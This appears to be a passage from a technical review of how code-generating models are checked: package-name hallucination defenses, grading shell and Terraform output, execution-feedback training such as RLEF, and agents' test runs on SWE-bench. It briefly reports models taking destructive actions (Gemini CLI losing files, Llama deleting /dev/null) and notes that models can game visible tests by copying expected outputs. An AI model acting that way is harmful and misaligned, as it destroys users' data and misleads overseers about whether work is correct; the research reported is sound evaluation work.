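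Asking another model is less reliable. When Llama 3.1 8B used up its attempts, Raj and Sahu's system handed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which produced acceptable code in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names, and Raj and Sahu recommend choosing the second model from a different family. Churilov's results give this some support, since any two of the five models shared only 17% to 34% of their combined invented names. Choosing a different family would not help with the 104 names that all five models invented.

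Of these methods, only classifiers target wrong packages that already exist, but the evidence for them is thin. Raj and Sahu's classifier considers ten features, including the length of the name and its similarity to popular packages. Its decisions depend mostly on how many maintainers the package's registry record lists and whether the record links to GitHub, a site where developers publish code. A hand-written rule using only those two features performed as well. The test sets contained between 2 and 12 invented names per model, too few for a precise estimate. PyPI also hides the number of maintainers from most outsiders, so a genuine package can appear to have none. An attacker could make a package look more credible by adding a GitHub link, which Raj and Sahu did not test.

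Hillah and colleagues' detector reports a probability instead of a simple warning. If a package is less than 180 days old and lists no author, the detector gives it a 30% chance of being a problem. The researchers set this figure by judgement and intend to revise it as people check flagged packages. Among 1,734 programs, the registry-record rules raised ten flags that a lookup could not, all for two young packages that the prompts had mentioned by name. Hillah and colleagues did not judge either package malicious, and both may be legitimate. A team could have a person review packages above 20%, including these two, and block only those above 90%.

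A model writes a package name one token at a time, so PackMonitor can intervene before the name is complete. Suppose the model has written `pip install` and is about to add `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI (the package is called `protobuf`, and `google.protobuf` is its import name). Before each token, PackMonitor checks which continuations could still lead to one of 706,618 listed names and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. PackMonitor does not change text outside install commands.

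In tests on five small models, PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero, from between 3.25% and 8.39%, but replies took 7% to 28% longer. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples without invented packages, reduced the rate for DeepSeek-Coder from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left the HumanEval score unchanged, but this is a limited test of side effects because PackMonitor acts only when a model writes an install command, which short programming problems rarely require.

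The zero follows from the design, since PackMonitor permits only names on the list that defines a valid package. The model can still pick the wrong package. If it cannot write `google-protobuf`, it has to continue with some listed name, which could belong to an unrelated package or a lookalike. An installation that would have failed could then succeed with the wrong package. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

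A shorter list would reduce that risk. Liu and colleagues note that PackMonitor can use a curated list instead of the whole registry, and a firm could apply the same list to a lookup. Either check would then reject a registered lookalike that nobody at the firm had approved, but would also reject useful packages until someone added them to the list. PackMonitor would still need to cover more of the places where package names appear. The version that Liu and colleagues tested monitors `pip install` commands in chat replies, so a coding agent could still write an invented name into a requirements file, which lists the packages a project needs, and install it from there.

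## Shell commands and infrastructure configuration written without being run

A shell command's effect depends on the machine that runs it, so a lookup can't show whether the command is right in the way a registry lookup shows whether a package name exists. `days_overdue` returns the same number for the same two dates on any computer with the date library, but `sed -i 's/2025/2026/' invoices.csv`, which replaces text in a file, works on most Linux systems and fails on a Mac. The Mac's version of `sed` requires a backup suffix after `-i`, so it reads the replacement instruction as the suffix and stops with an error.

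What a command does also depends on which files exist and which programs are running. *BashCoder-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to write sturdier Bash scripts, gives the example of a script that stops a service and then updates it. If the stop command fails without a warning, the script updates a program that is still running. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files after trying to move them into a folder that did not exist.

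Such mistakes can be permanent. Suppose the manager wants to delete the 2025 invoices. The correct command is `find invoices -name '2025*' -delete`. But `find` processes its conditions from left to right, so if the model puts `-delete` before `-name`, the command deletes the whole folder. Both versions have valid syntax, use real options and return an exit status of zero. Software projects often have tests that would catch a bad function, but hardly anyone writes a test for a command they mean to run once.

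### Grading a command

A benchmark for commands needs a way to recognise a correct answer, and two correct answers can look different. Both `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` report the size of a folder, but the first prints a plain number and the second adds a unit. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) tested several graders on 300 requests, each with two correct commands. A good grader should accept these pairs and reject another 300 made by combining commands for different requests.

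| Grader | Correct pairs accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (BLEU) | 39% | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads both commands | 51% | 76% |
| Run both, compare the output text | 65% | 82% |
| Run both, GPT-4 compares the outputs | 91% | 95% |

Running the commands helps a great deal, but the mismatched pairs were easy to reject because they came from unrelated requests. The 95% figure is therefore little evidence of performance on nearly correct commands, such as those with the right program but one wrong option. The test used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a newer model may be a better judge. Some benchmarks still rely on a model's judgement. *Think Fast* (2026) has a model decide whether each answer to its 131 Bash tasks is equivalent to a reference command.

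The reference commands can be wrong as well. When Westenfelder and colleagues checked the 224 tasks in an earlier benchmark by hand, they found 11 duplicates and 102 tasks with a faulty request, command or test environment. *KaliBench* (2026), which scores commands for security tools without running them, lists similar faults from its own manual review. One reference command swaps the input and output files of a conversion, so it could overwrite the file the user wanted to convert. Another has `--g` instead of the option `-g`. A grader that compares text would lower a model's score for giving the correct command in these cases.

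GPT-4o, the best model that Westenfelder and colleagues tested, got 74% of the requests right, and the smallest Llama model got 12%. These scores came from a cheaper grader that was right 90% of the time, so gaps of a few points mean little. The researchers sorted the failures into invalid syntax, a program that cannot do the job, and extra text around the command. Extra text caused many of the small models' failures. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's score rose from 26% to 58% when the researchers extracted only the command from its reply.

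When asked to remove empty folders, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a suitable `find` command but then added `rm -f /dev/null`. Linux programs send unwanted output to `/dev/null`, and deleting it corrupted the container, an isolated environment that the researchers could replace. On a personal computer, the user would have had to repair the system.

### Quoting, and a second shell

Newer models can write single commands reliably when the request contains every necessary detail. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 56 tasks that depend on quoting, the rules that determine whether Bash treats characters as plain text or as instructions. One task asks for a file that contains the word "date" between backticks. A simple `echo` command writes today's date instead, because Bash runs anything between backticks. The researchers ran each answer in a fresh folder and checked the result,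 such as the exact contents of a file. Six hosted models, using their providers' shell tools, got between 85.7% and 98.0% of the tasks right.

The exit status was a poor guide to the failures. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed runs, depending on the setting, returned zero.

Scores also fell sharply when a correct command had to pass through a second shell, as often happens with commands for remote machines or containers. For example, `rm "final report.csv"` deletes one file with a space in its name. Wrapping it in another pair of quotes gives `bash -c "rm "final report.csv""`. The first inner quote closes the outer one, so Bash runs `rm final`, which deletes a different file if one has that name.

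GPT-5.6 Sol's commands succeeded on 94.6% of the tasks when run directly, but on only 30.4% when Li and colleagues passed the same commands through a second shell. When they added a sentence about the second shell to the prompt, the model wrote different commands, which succeeded on 91.1% of the tasks. Five of the other seven model configurations also improved with this information. The model could usually write a working command, then, but it had to be told how the harness would deliver it.

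### Checking before running

Some faults in a shell command can be found without running it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, describes a checker that uses Bash to check the syntax, looks for the program on the machine, and compares each option with the program's help text. Althoubi tested it on 1,986 correct commands from a collection of human-written examples and on 7,944 commands with a deliberate fault. The checker caught every syntax error, every missing program, and 91.6% of the nonexistent options. It also flagged 10.0% of the correct commands, because help texts leave out some real options. Letting the most ambiguous options through lowered that figure to 7.0%.

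The overall detection rate of 95.8% depends on the mix of faults. Althoubi altered commands to create equal numbers of four kinds of fault, and models may make these mistakes in other proportions. All four kinds also make the command invalid on that machine. The checker would accept the misplaced `-delete`, a path to the wrong folder, or `rm final`. ShellCheck, a widely used program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, does only a little better on errors like the last one, flagging 34.6% of the commands in QuoteBench that failed solely because of the second shell.

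### A storage bucket with a taken name

Infrastructure configuration describes servers, networks and storage in text files, and a tool then creates them in a cloud account. Terraform does this for many cloud providers, while CloudFormation works only with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Kubernetes manages programs that run in containers.

Suppose the manager's firm wants to keep its invoices in a storage bucket, a named container for files on AWS. The model writes this Terraform file:

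```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region = "eu-west-2"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
  bucket = "overdue-invoices"
}
```

Terraform can parse the file, so the syntax is valid. The file also passes `terraform validate`, which compares it with the list of settings that the AWS plugin accepts. That command would reject `bucket_name = "overdue-invoices"`, because the setting is called `bucket`.

Then `terraform plan` works out what would change. Terraform's state file, which records the resources it manages, contains no bucket, so the plan shows one resource to add and none to change or destroy. Terraform does not check with AWS whether the name is available.

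Finally, `terraform apply` sends the request, and AWS refuses it because another company already has a bucket called `overdue-invoices`. Bucket names normally have to be unique across AWS accounts. The model could not have learned that the name was taken from the file or the plan, but it can from the error message. A longer name that includes the firm's name would probably work.

If a colleague had created the bucket by hand in the firm's own account, the plan would look the same, because the bucket would still be missing from Terraform's record. The sensible fix, however, would be to bring the existing bucket under Terraform's control. Renaming the bucket in the file would remove the error but leave the firm with two buckets, one of them empty.

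### Deployment after rounds of error messages

IaC-Eval, the first benchmark for generating infrastructure configuration, came out in 2024 and used Terraform tasks for AWS. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 19.36% of them on the first attempt, compared with 86.6% of a set of Python tasks. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that giving the model relevant documentation helped most, while worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and further conversation helped only a little. IaC-Eval did not deploy anything, so it would have missed errors that appear only on deployment, such as a bucket name that is already taken.

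Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, deployed the templates that models wrote. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. They chose CloudFormation partly because it can delete, in one operation, everything a template created, whereas a failed Terraform deployment can leave some resources behind. Their system, IaCGen, runs each template through a format check, a check against CloudFormation's rules, and a real deployment in a test account. After a failure, the model at first receives only the name of the failed stage. If the template fails the same stage again after two such hints, the model receives the full error message.

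The table gives the percentage of tasks for which a model had produced a deployable template by a given attempt.

| Model | 1st attempt | By 5th | By 10th | By 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2 | 64.9 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8 | 66.7 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 42.5 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9 | 53.6 | 68.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
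| o3-mini | 20.8 | 39.0 | 66.2 | 72.1 |
| Average | 24.6 | 51.6 | 70.7 | 74.8 |

The paper's abstract reports higher figures, above 90% for every model and 98% for the two Claude models. Those results allowed up to 25 attempts and hints from a cloud engineer who could consult the reference templates. With error messages alone, the average reached about 75%.

Of the templates that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed when the researchers tried to deploy them. The most common error overall, at 14.7%, was a missing value. The model declared that the template needed a value, such as a network identifier, but left the user to fill it in.

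Some of those failures may reflect the test more than the model. The researchers' AWS account contained no resources at the start, so a template that relied on an existing network could not work there. A firm that already has a network might want such a template. The human hint for this error was to create the missing resource inside the template. This makes the deployment succeed but could give the firm a second network it did not ask for.

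A template can also deploy without meeting the request. In a random sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the models' final templates had all the resources and settings that an expert considered necessary. The feedback loop did not check for them, so a model could stop as soon as AWS accepted its template.

### Newer models on Terraform

IaC-Eval v2, Jouini's successor to the original benchmark, updates 186 Terraform tasks for the current version of the AWS plugin. It tests each answer with `terraform validate`, then `terraform plan`, then a written policy that lists what the request requires. An answer that fails one stage does not reach the next. The table shows the outcomes for the 186 answers.

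| Model and help | Passed | Failed validate | Failed plan | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 77 | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 116 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 131 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| The same, with up to three retries | 157 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| The same, with the policy's text | 173 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

GPT-5.4 makes far fewer validation errors than GPT-4o, so more of its answers reach the policy check and fail there. When GPT-4o can retry, its policy failures also rise, from 9 to 14, because the retries fix validation errors that had kept answers from reaching that check.

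An error message can also identify a fault without giving the remedy. When a model invents a setting, `terraform validate` flags the setting as unexpected but doesn't always show which one to use instead. After retries, invented settings caused 27 of the 69 remaining failures for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model, but only 2 of 29 for GPT-4o.

Some failures in the table were not caused by bad configurations. GPT-4o had 14 policy failures left after its retries, and 11 of them disappeared once the model could read the policy. Jouini found that these policies required particular labels, such as `example`, that were not in the requests. Four other tasks failed every time because the configuration referred to a zip file that was missing from the test environment. GPT-5.4 had only one attempt and no documentation, so its 116 is not an upper limit for newer models.

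Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked seven models for Terraform configurations for storage buckets, encryption keys and networks, and collected 510 answers from each. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on `terraform validate`, 85.3%, but 26.9% of those valid answers then failed `terraform plan`. Claude Opus 4 passed validation less often, at 80.4%, but only 11.5% of its valid answers failed `terraform plan`. Of the 413 planning failures across all models, 346 came from a variable with no value. A user could supply many of those values in a minute, so these files may be closer to working than the planning failure rates suggest.

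A configuration that produces a plan without errors can still be insecure. Vargas and colleagues compared configurations from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompts didn't mention security, none of the configurations passed every rule in Checkov, a program that scans for insecure settings. With detailed security instructions, 23.1% of Claude Opus 4's configurations passed every rule, compared with fewer than 2% of those from each of the other two models.

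Tests written for a particular project can check more than validity. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) gives models existing cloud code to edit and runs unit tests on the result. Mistral Large's edits fitted into the existing code 89% of the time, but only 14% of its solutions were correct.

### Dry runs and disposable environments

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For the manager's invoices, replacing `-delete` with `-print` makes `find` list the files it would have deleted. If `-delete` was misplaced, the list would contain the whole folder, and the manager could see the mistake before losing any files. `terraform plan` can show that a small change to a database's settings would make Terraform destroy the database and create a new one. This is probably the best reason to read a plan, since any later error message would come too late to save the data.

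Dry runs are less useful for a sequence of commands. If a script creates a folder and then moves files into it, a preview of the second step has no folder to work with because the first step has not run. The state of the machine can also change between the preview and the real run.

A dry run reveals more when it checks more of the real system. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of security repairs that models made to Terraform files, ran `terraform plan` with made-up credentials and no connection to a cloud account. Even this isolated plan rejected most of the repaired files from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, of which only 39.6% passed, but an isolated plan cannot compare a file with what is already in the account.

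Kubernetes users can check a configuration file on their own computer or send it to the cluster (the group of machines that will run the programs) for a server-side dry run, in which the cluster applies its own rules to the file but saves nothing. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) used only local checks and leaves the server-side dry run for later work. Even a server-side dry run would not start the program, so a misspelled name for the program's image, the package that the cluster must download, would show up only in a real deployment.

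People can run a command or apply a configuration in a disposable environment, where mistakes do little harm. Westenfelder and colleagues advise people to try model-written commands in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. *NaSh* (2025) proposes a shell that does this for the user and summarises each command's effects. Such a sandbox can discard changes to files but cannot recall an email to a customer, so the manager's late-payment program would also need a fake mail server.

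Checks on a running system need a baseline measurement from before any changes. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of deployment tasks, found that an agent that did nothing earned some credit on 65 of 136 tasks. For example, a check that a website responds may pass before anyone has repaired the fault.

Deploying to a separate AWS test account would have shown that the bucket's name was taken, since AWS refuses a name only in response to a real request. The test account would still differ from the firm's own in its permissions, limits and existing resources. If `overdue-invoices` had been free, the test would have succeeded and claimed the name, so the same file would have failed in the firm's real account until somebody deleted the test bucket.

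## Experiments that feed the results of execution back to the model

An error in a cloud account can come from what the account already contains as well as from what the model wrote. Failures on short programming problems are easier to interpret because the prompt describes everything the program needs, so the model must have made a mistake in the code or misread the request.

In the basic experiment, a model writes a program, a harness runs it on some tests, and the model receives the results and writes a new version. Another round may follow. Researchers then compare the final programs with those the model produces when it revises its code without running it. If the same tests provide the feedback and decide the final score, a model can succeed by fitting its program to them, so careful researchers keep some tests hidden for scoring.

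### One round of revision

Suppose the manager asks for a function that adds up all invoices that are at least 30 days late, and the model writes this:

```python
def late_total(invoices):
    total = 0
    for customer, amount, days in invoices:
        if days > 30:
            total += amount
    return round(totals, 2)
```

A test supplies two invoices, one for £100 that is 30 days late and one for £50 that is 45 days late, and expects 150. Python stops at the last line with `NameError: name 'totals' is not defined`. The message identifies the line and the faulty name, so the model changes `totals` to `total`, which completes one round.

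The harness runs the new version, which returns 50. The feedback now shows only that the test expected 150 and got 50, and the model has to find the cause. The code has `>` where the request calls for `>=`, so it leaves out the invoice that is exactly 30 days late. A model could instead guess wrongly that the loop skips the first invoice, and rewrite the loop. Without any run, the model might have found both errors by rereading the code, but nothing would have directed it to either.

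### Revising with and without a run

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this comparison in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. They put worked examples of debugging in the prompt instead of retraining the models. In one condition, the model explained its program in ordinary language and then decided whether to revise it. In another, it also received test results.

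The table gives the percentage of correct programs on two tasks. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and TransCoder involves translating C++ functions into Python. Codex here is an early OpenAI code model, not the later agent of the same name.

| Task and model | First attempt | Revised without running tests | Revised with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
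| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 |

GPT-4's translations improved by 0.7 points without test results and by 13.1 points with them. Chen, Lin and colleagues call GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overconfident when nobody ran the tests, because the models tended to accept their first programs as correct.

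Test results help partly by showing which programs need work. Codex's translation score rose from 80.4% to 89.3% when the harness ran the tests but reported only that a translation was wrong, and the full results added just 2.3 points more. GPT-4 gained more from the full results, scoring 88.8% with them and 80.9% with the verdict alone. When the tests were not run, the model had to judge its programs itself, which could lower its score. Codex's MBPP score fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it revised its programs based on its own one-line verdicts.

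The TransCoder gains probably overstate the real improvement, since the model saw all ten tests used to score it. On MBPP it saw one of the three tests, and the gains were between 6.6 and 8.4 points.

### Repairing a program or writing another

Another option after a program fails is to discard it and ask the same model to write a new one from scratch. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared this with repair. Both methods run the tests, but the model reads the results only when it makes a repair. If a model solves a particular problem in 40% of its attempts, a fresh attempt after a failure still has a 40% chance of success, so a repair is worth making only if its chance is higher.

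With GPT-4, the advantage of repair was small and depended on how many first programs the model wrote and how many times it repaired each one. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, ten first programs with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher than the same number of independent programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 3% lower. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and that repeatedly repairing a bad program achieves little.

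Before each repair, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong. To test these explanations, the researchers took 40 of its failed programs and replaced its explanations with ones written by 16 human participants. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6% overall, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems.

The programs and problem descriptions were the same in both conditions, so the people had found something in them that GPT-4 had missed. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. The participants expressed uncertainty in 7 of their explanations, and GPT-4 did so in none.

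### When the model writes the tests

The tests in these experiments were correct, but the manager who wants a script for overdue invoices probably won't supply any. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to write their own tests, ten per problem, and tried two ways of using them.

Feedback after the run consisted of the test's input, the expected output, and the program's actual output. Feedback on intermediate values consisted of the test's input and the values of the program's variables before and after each block of code. It did not include the expected output or whether the program had passed the test, so the model had to decide from the input and variable values whether the program solved the problem correctly.

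The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more grading tests. The last three columns show the scores after two rounds of revision. In the column for correct tests, the model received feedback after the run.

| Model | First attempt | Correct tests | Self-written tests, feedback after the run | Self-written tests, intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
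| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

When the models ran their code on tests they had written themselves and then revised it using the results, every model did worse than on its first attempt. The models often wrote the wrong expected output in their tests. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but all ten were right in only 59% of its test sets, and in 44.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder's.

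In one HumanEval problem, a wrong test led GPT-4o to break correct code. The function `can_arrange` has to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. In the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every number after the first is smaller than the one before it, so the answer is 4, counting positions from 0. GPT-4o wrote a correct function but then wrote a test that expected 1 instead of 4. When the function failed the test, GPT-4o changed its correct interpretation of the condition and produced a wrong function. When it received intermediate values from the program instead, it traced them, found that they matched the problem's description, and left the function unchanged.

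This happens most on easy problems because most of the programs are correct. For every 100 HumanEval+ problems, GPT-4o's first program is correct on about 88, and about 41 of its test sets contain an error. If program errors and test errors were unrelated, about 36 correct programs would fail a test, compared with at most 12 incorrect ones. A failure would then be more likely to come from a bad test than from a bad program. Chen, Tao and colleagues found more correct programs than incorrect ones among those that failed self-written tests on HumanEval and MBPP.

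On harder problems, more of the first programs are wrong, so a failure is better evidence of a bug. GPT-4o initially solved 46.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Two rounds of full feedback after the run raised this to 48.0%, and telling the model only that its program had failed raised it to 49.1%. The simpler feedback may have worked better because it could not include a wrong expected output. The other three models still solved fewer problems with full feedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3%.

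Feedback with intermediate values raised all four models' scores on LiveCodeBench by only 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds. The paper concludes that this kind of feedback consistently does better than feedback after the run, but GPT-4o's result with the bare verdict is an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also finished below its first attempt on HumanEval+ with either kind of feedback. The method works as well as it does because the models rarely chose invalid inputs for their tests, even when they got the expected outputs wrong. Running a program on a valid input still shows how the program behaves.

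### Training a model to use the feedback

Even with correct tests, a model's programs may improve little if it uses the results poorly. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave models a budget of three programs for each problem in CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. The model could write three programs independently, or write one and revise it up to twice using test results. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each model, including Llama models that the researchers had trained with their own method.

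| Model | Independent programs | Revisions with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before the training, feedback helped about as much as another independent try. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program again, even though the feedback included its errors.

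In reinforcement learning with execution feedback (RLEF), the model writes a program during training and the harness runs it on a few public tests. If any fail, the harness adds the results to the conversation and the model tries again, for up to three attempts in total. The harness then runs the last program on hidden tests as well. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a penalty of 0.2 for each reply that does not contain valid code. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

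Feedback on a public test includes the expected output, so a model rewarded only for passing public tests could copy that output into its program. The hidden tests are there to prevent this.

To check whether the trained models used the content of the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors. But the chance of at least one success in ten tries fell only slightly, which suggests that some of the gain comes from trying a wider variety of programs. Practice at contest problems also contributed. When the researchers trained the 70B model on single attempts without feedback, and gave it feedback only after training, it solved 32.9% of the problems. Learning to use feedback may account for much of the remaining rise to 40.1%.

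RLEF gives the same reward whether the model succeeds on its first program or its third. *MusaCoder* (2026), a paper on generating code for graphics processors, warns that rewarding only the final or best program encourages weak first drafts and heavy reliance on feedback, so its training method keeps most of the pressure on the first program. A model with weak first drafts would be a poor choice for anyone who uses it without tools, since they would receive the first draft untested.

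The 8B Llama model's score on independent programs fell from 11.8% to 9.7% after RLEF, which seems to fit this warning. But its score fell by a similar amount when the researchers trained it on single attempts, where it had no feedback to rely on. The 70B model's independent programs improved.

*MURPHY* (2025), by contrast, rewards a failed program if it leads to a successful revision. Suppose a first program passes 20% of the tests, and the model uses its error messages to write two revisions, which pass 100% and 40%. Under one rule, the first program gets the score of its best revision, so its credit rises from 0.2 to 1. Under another, it gets the average of its own score and the revisions' mean score, (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, if later rewards count in full. The aim is to distinguish failures that reveal something useful from those that do not. With models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, the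 method solved up to 6 percentage points more problems than the best earlier method for training on feedback over several attempts.

The best-revision rule gives a failed first program as much credit as one that passed every test. This is close to the incentive MusaCoder's designers wanted to avoid. However, the two papers cover different tasks, and neither result shows which approach produces better first drafts.

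Another successor to RLEF uses predicted results in place of real ones. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what their own programs would print, then used the predictions as feedback. A version of Code World Model, trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs, correctly predicted the output of its own programs in 80.2% of cases on one set of contest problems and 86.5% on another. The researchers report that revising with predicted results gave consistent gains, with a relatively small loss compared with using real results.

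That finding weakens the case for running code, but only for programs like those written for contests. They read and print text, so predicting their output requires no knowledge of a particular machine. A model would still have to guess the column name in the manager's spreadsheet. Maimon and colleagues also used real execution during training, and had the model predict the feedback only during testing.

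### Which errors feedback removes

In *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026), repair rates varied with how much the error message revealed. McAndrews tested models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A model wrote a program, the harness ran it on the benchmark's tests, and the model had up to three chances to revise it using the error message. The loop ended as soon as the program passed.

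Over five runs, llama3.2 3B solved an average of 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval problems without feedback and 94.0 with it. On MBPP, its average rose from 255.8 to 286.2 out of 427. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a model of the same size that specialises in code, gained less, going from 133.6 to 139.6 on HumanEval and from 295.4 to 307.2 on MBPP. On both benchmarks, it solved more problems without feedback than llama3.2 did with it.

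Some of these gains may be due to luck over repeated attempts. McAndrews used the same tests to provide feedback, stop the loop and score the result, and, unlike Olausson and colleagues, did not compare revising programs with writing new ones.

The next table shows how often a revision fixed each type of error. The ranges cover different combinations of models, and the syntax figures are based on very few cases.

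| Python error | What went wrong | Fixed on HumanEval | Fixed on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| `NameError` | The program used an undefined name | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| `SyntaxError` | Python could not parse the program | 100% | 40% |
| `TypeError` | An operation received the wrong type of value | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| `AssertionError` | A test found a wrong answer | 4–24% | 7–35% |

A `NameError` message includes the missing name, as in the first round with `late_total`, while an `AssertionError` shows at most that the answer was wrong and what the test expected. Even a clear message does not always lead to a fix. On two HumanEval problems, every model used the same nonexistent name and kept using it in every run, despite an error message that identified the mistake.

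Feedback can also introduce errors if the model keeps revising a program that is already correct. In a single run, McAndrews made the models continue revising programs that had passed. llama3.2 broke 33 of its 76 correct programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder broke 19 of 132. Correct tests therefore help both by exposing faults and by ending the revisions. Tests written by the model are less reliable for ending them, since a wrong test keeps the model revising correct code.

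Chen, Lin and colleagues seem to report the opposite pattern. Of the MBPP programs that GPT-4 repaired, 69.2% had given wrong outputs and 30.8% had crashed. But these figures are shares of the successful repairs, not success rates. If wrong outputs were much more common than crashes, they could make up most of the repairs even if the model fixed a smaller proportion of them. Many of the programs were also close to correct. More than 10% of the first programs needed only a change in the order or type of the function's arguments, which the model could infer from how the test called the function.

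Larger or better-trained models can correct wrong answers more often than the small models did. After RLEF, the Llama models recovered more often from every category of error that Gehring and colleagues counted. The models' first programs also gave fewer wrong outputs, but more of them exceeded the time limit.

A misread requirement is harder to remove because the code can run without an error message. McAndrews counts misreadings together with other wrong answers, such as faulty arithmetic, so the repair rates do not show how many of each remain. In an example from Chen, Lin and colleagues, the request was for countries where English and French are official languages, but the model wrote a database query for countries where people speak both, whether officially or not. The query was valid, so the model had no error to act on. It corrected the query after explaining it in words and comparing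 the explanation with the request. On the full set of database questions, which came without tests, this procedure raised Codex's score from 81.3% to 84.1% and GPT-4's from 73.2% to 73.6%.

A test can expose a misreading only if it includes a case where the two readings give different answers. The test for `late_total` included one because one invoice was exactly 30 days late. If that invoice had been 31 days late, the version with `>` would have returned 150 and passed, and the loop would have stopped. The wrong function would also have passed a test the model wrote from the same misreading.

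## Experiments that withhold execution from coding agents

A coding agent that repairs a large software project decides for itself what to run. It can read the project's code and run the developers' existing tests, but researchers don't give it a set of correct tests, as they did in most of the experiments on short programs. To measure what running code adds in this setting, Lin and colleagues counted test runs in thousands of public trajectories, then compared the performance of three agents with and without permission to run tests.

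The tasks come from SWE-bench, so each agent starts with a copy of an open-source Python project and a report of a problem to fix.

### How often agents run tests

The 7,745 public trajectories cover four harnesses and twelve models. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 runs in the Mini-SWE-agent harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 18.7 in OpenHands. The harness also matters, since Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 15.9 runs in one and 10.5 in another.

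Lin and colleagues also divided each trajectory into thirds. GPT-4, the oldest model, made about 42% of its test runs in the first third. GPT-5.2 made 1.8% of its runs in the first third and 76.3% in the last. A newer model may understand the problem from the report alone and so have less need to reproduce it before editing.

On average, 57.9% of the test runs passed, and late runs passed more often than early ones for every combination of model and harness. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share rose from 42% in the first third to 72% in the last. The researchers take this as a sign that agents come to understand the problem and choose better tests. Another, simpler reason is that a test meant to reproduce a bug should fail until the bug is fixed, so a failed early run may have been the intended result. The counts therefore describe how agents work but can't establish whether the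 test runs helped.

### The same tasks with and without test runs

The controlled experiment used the first 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same benchmark. Three agents attempted each task under five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

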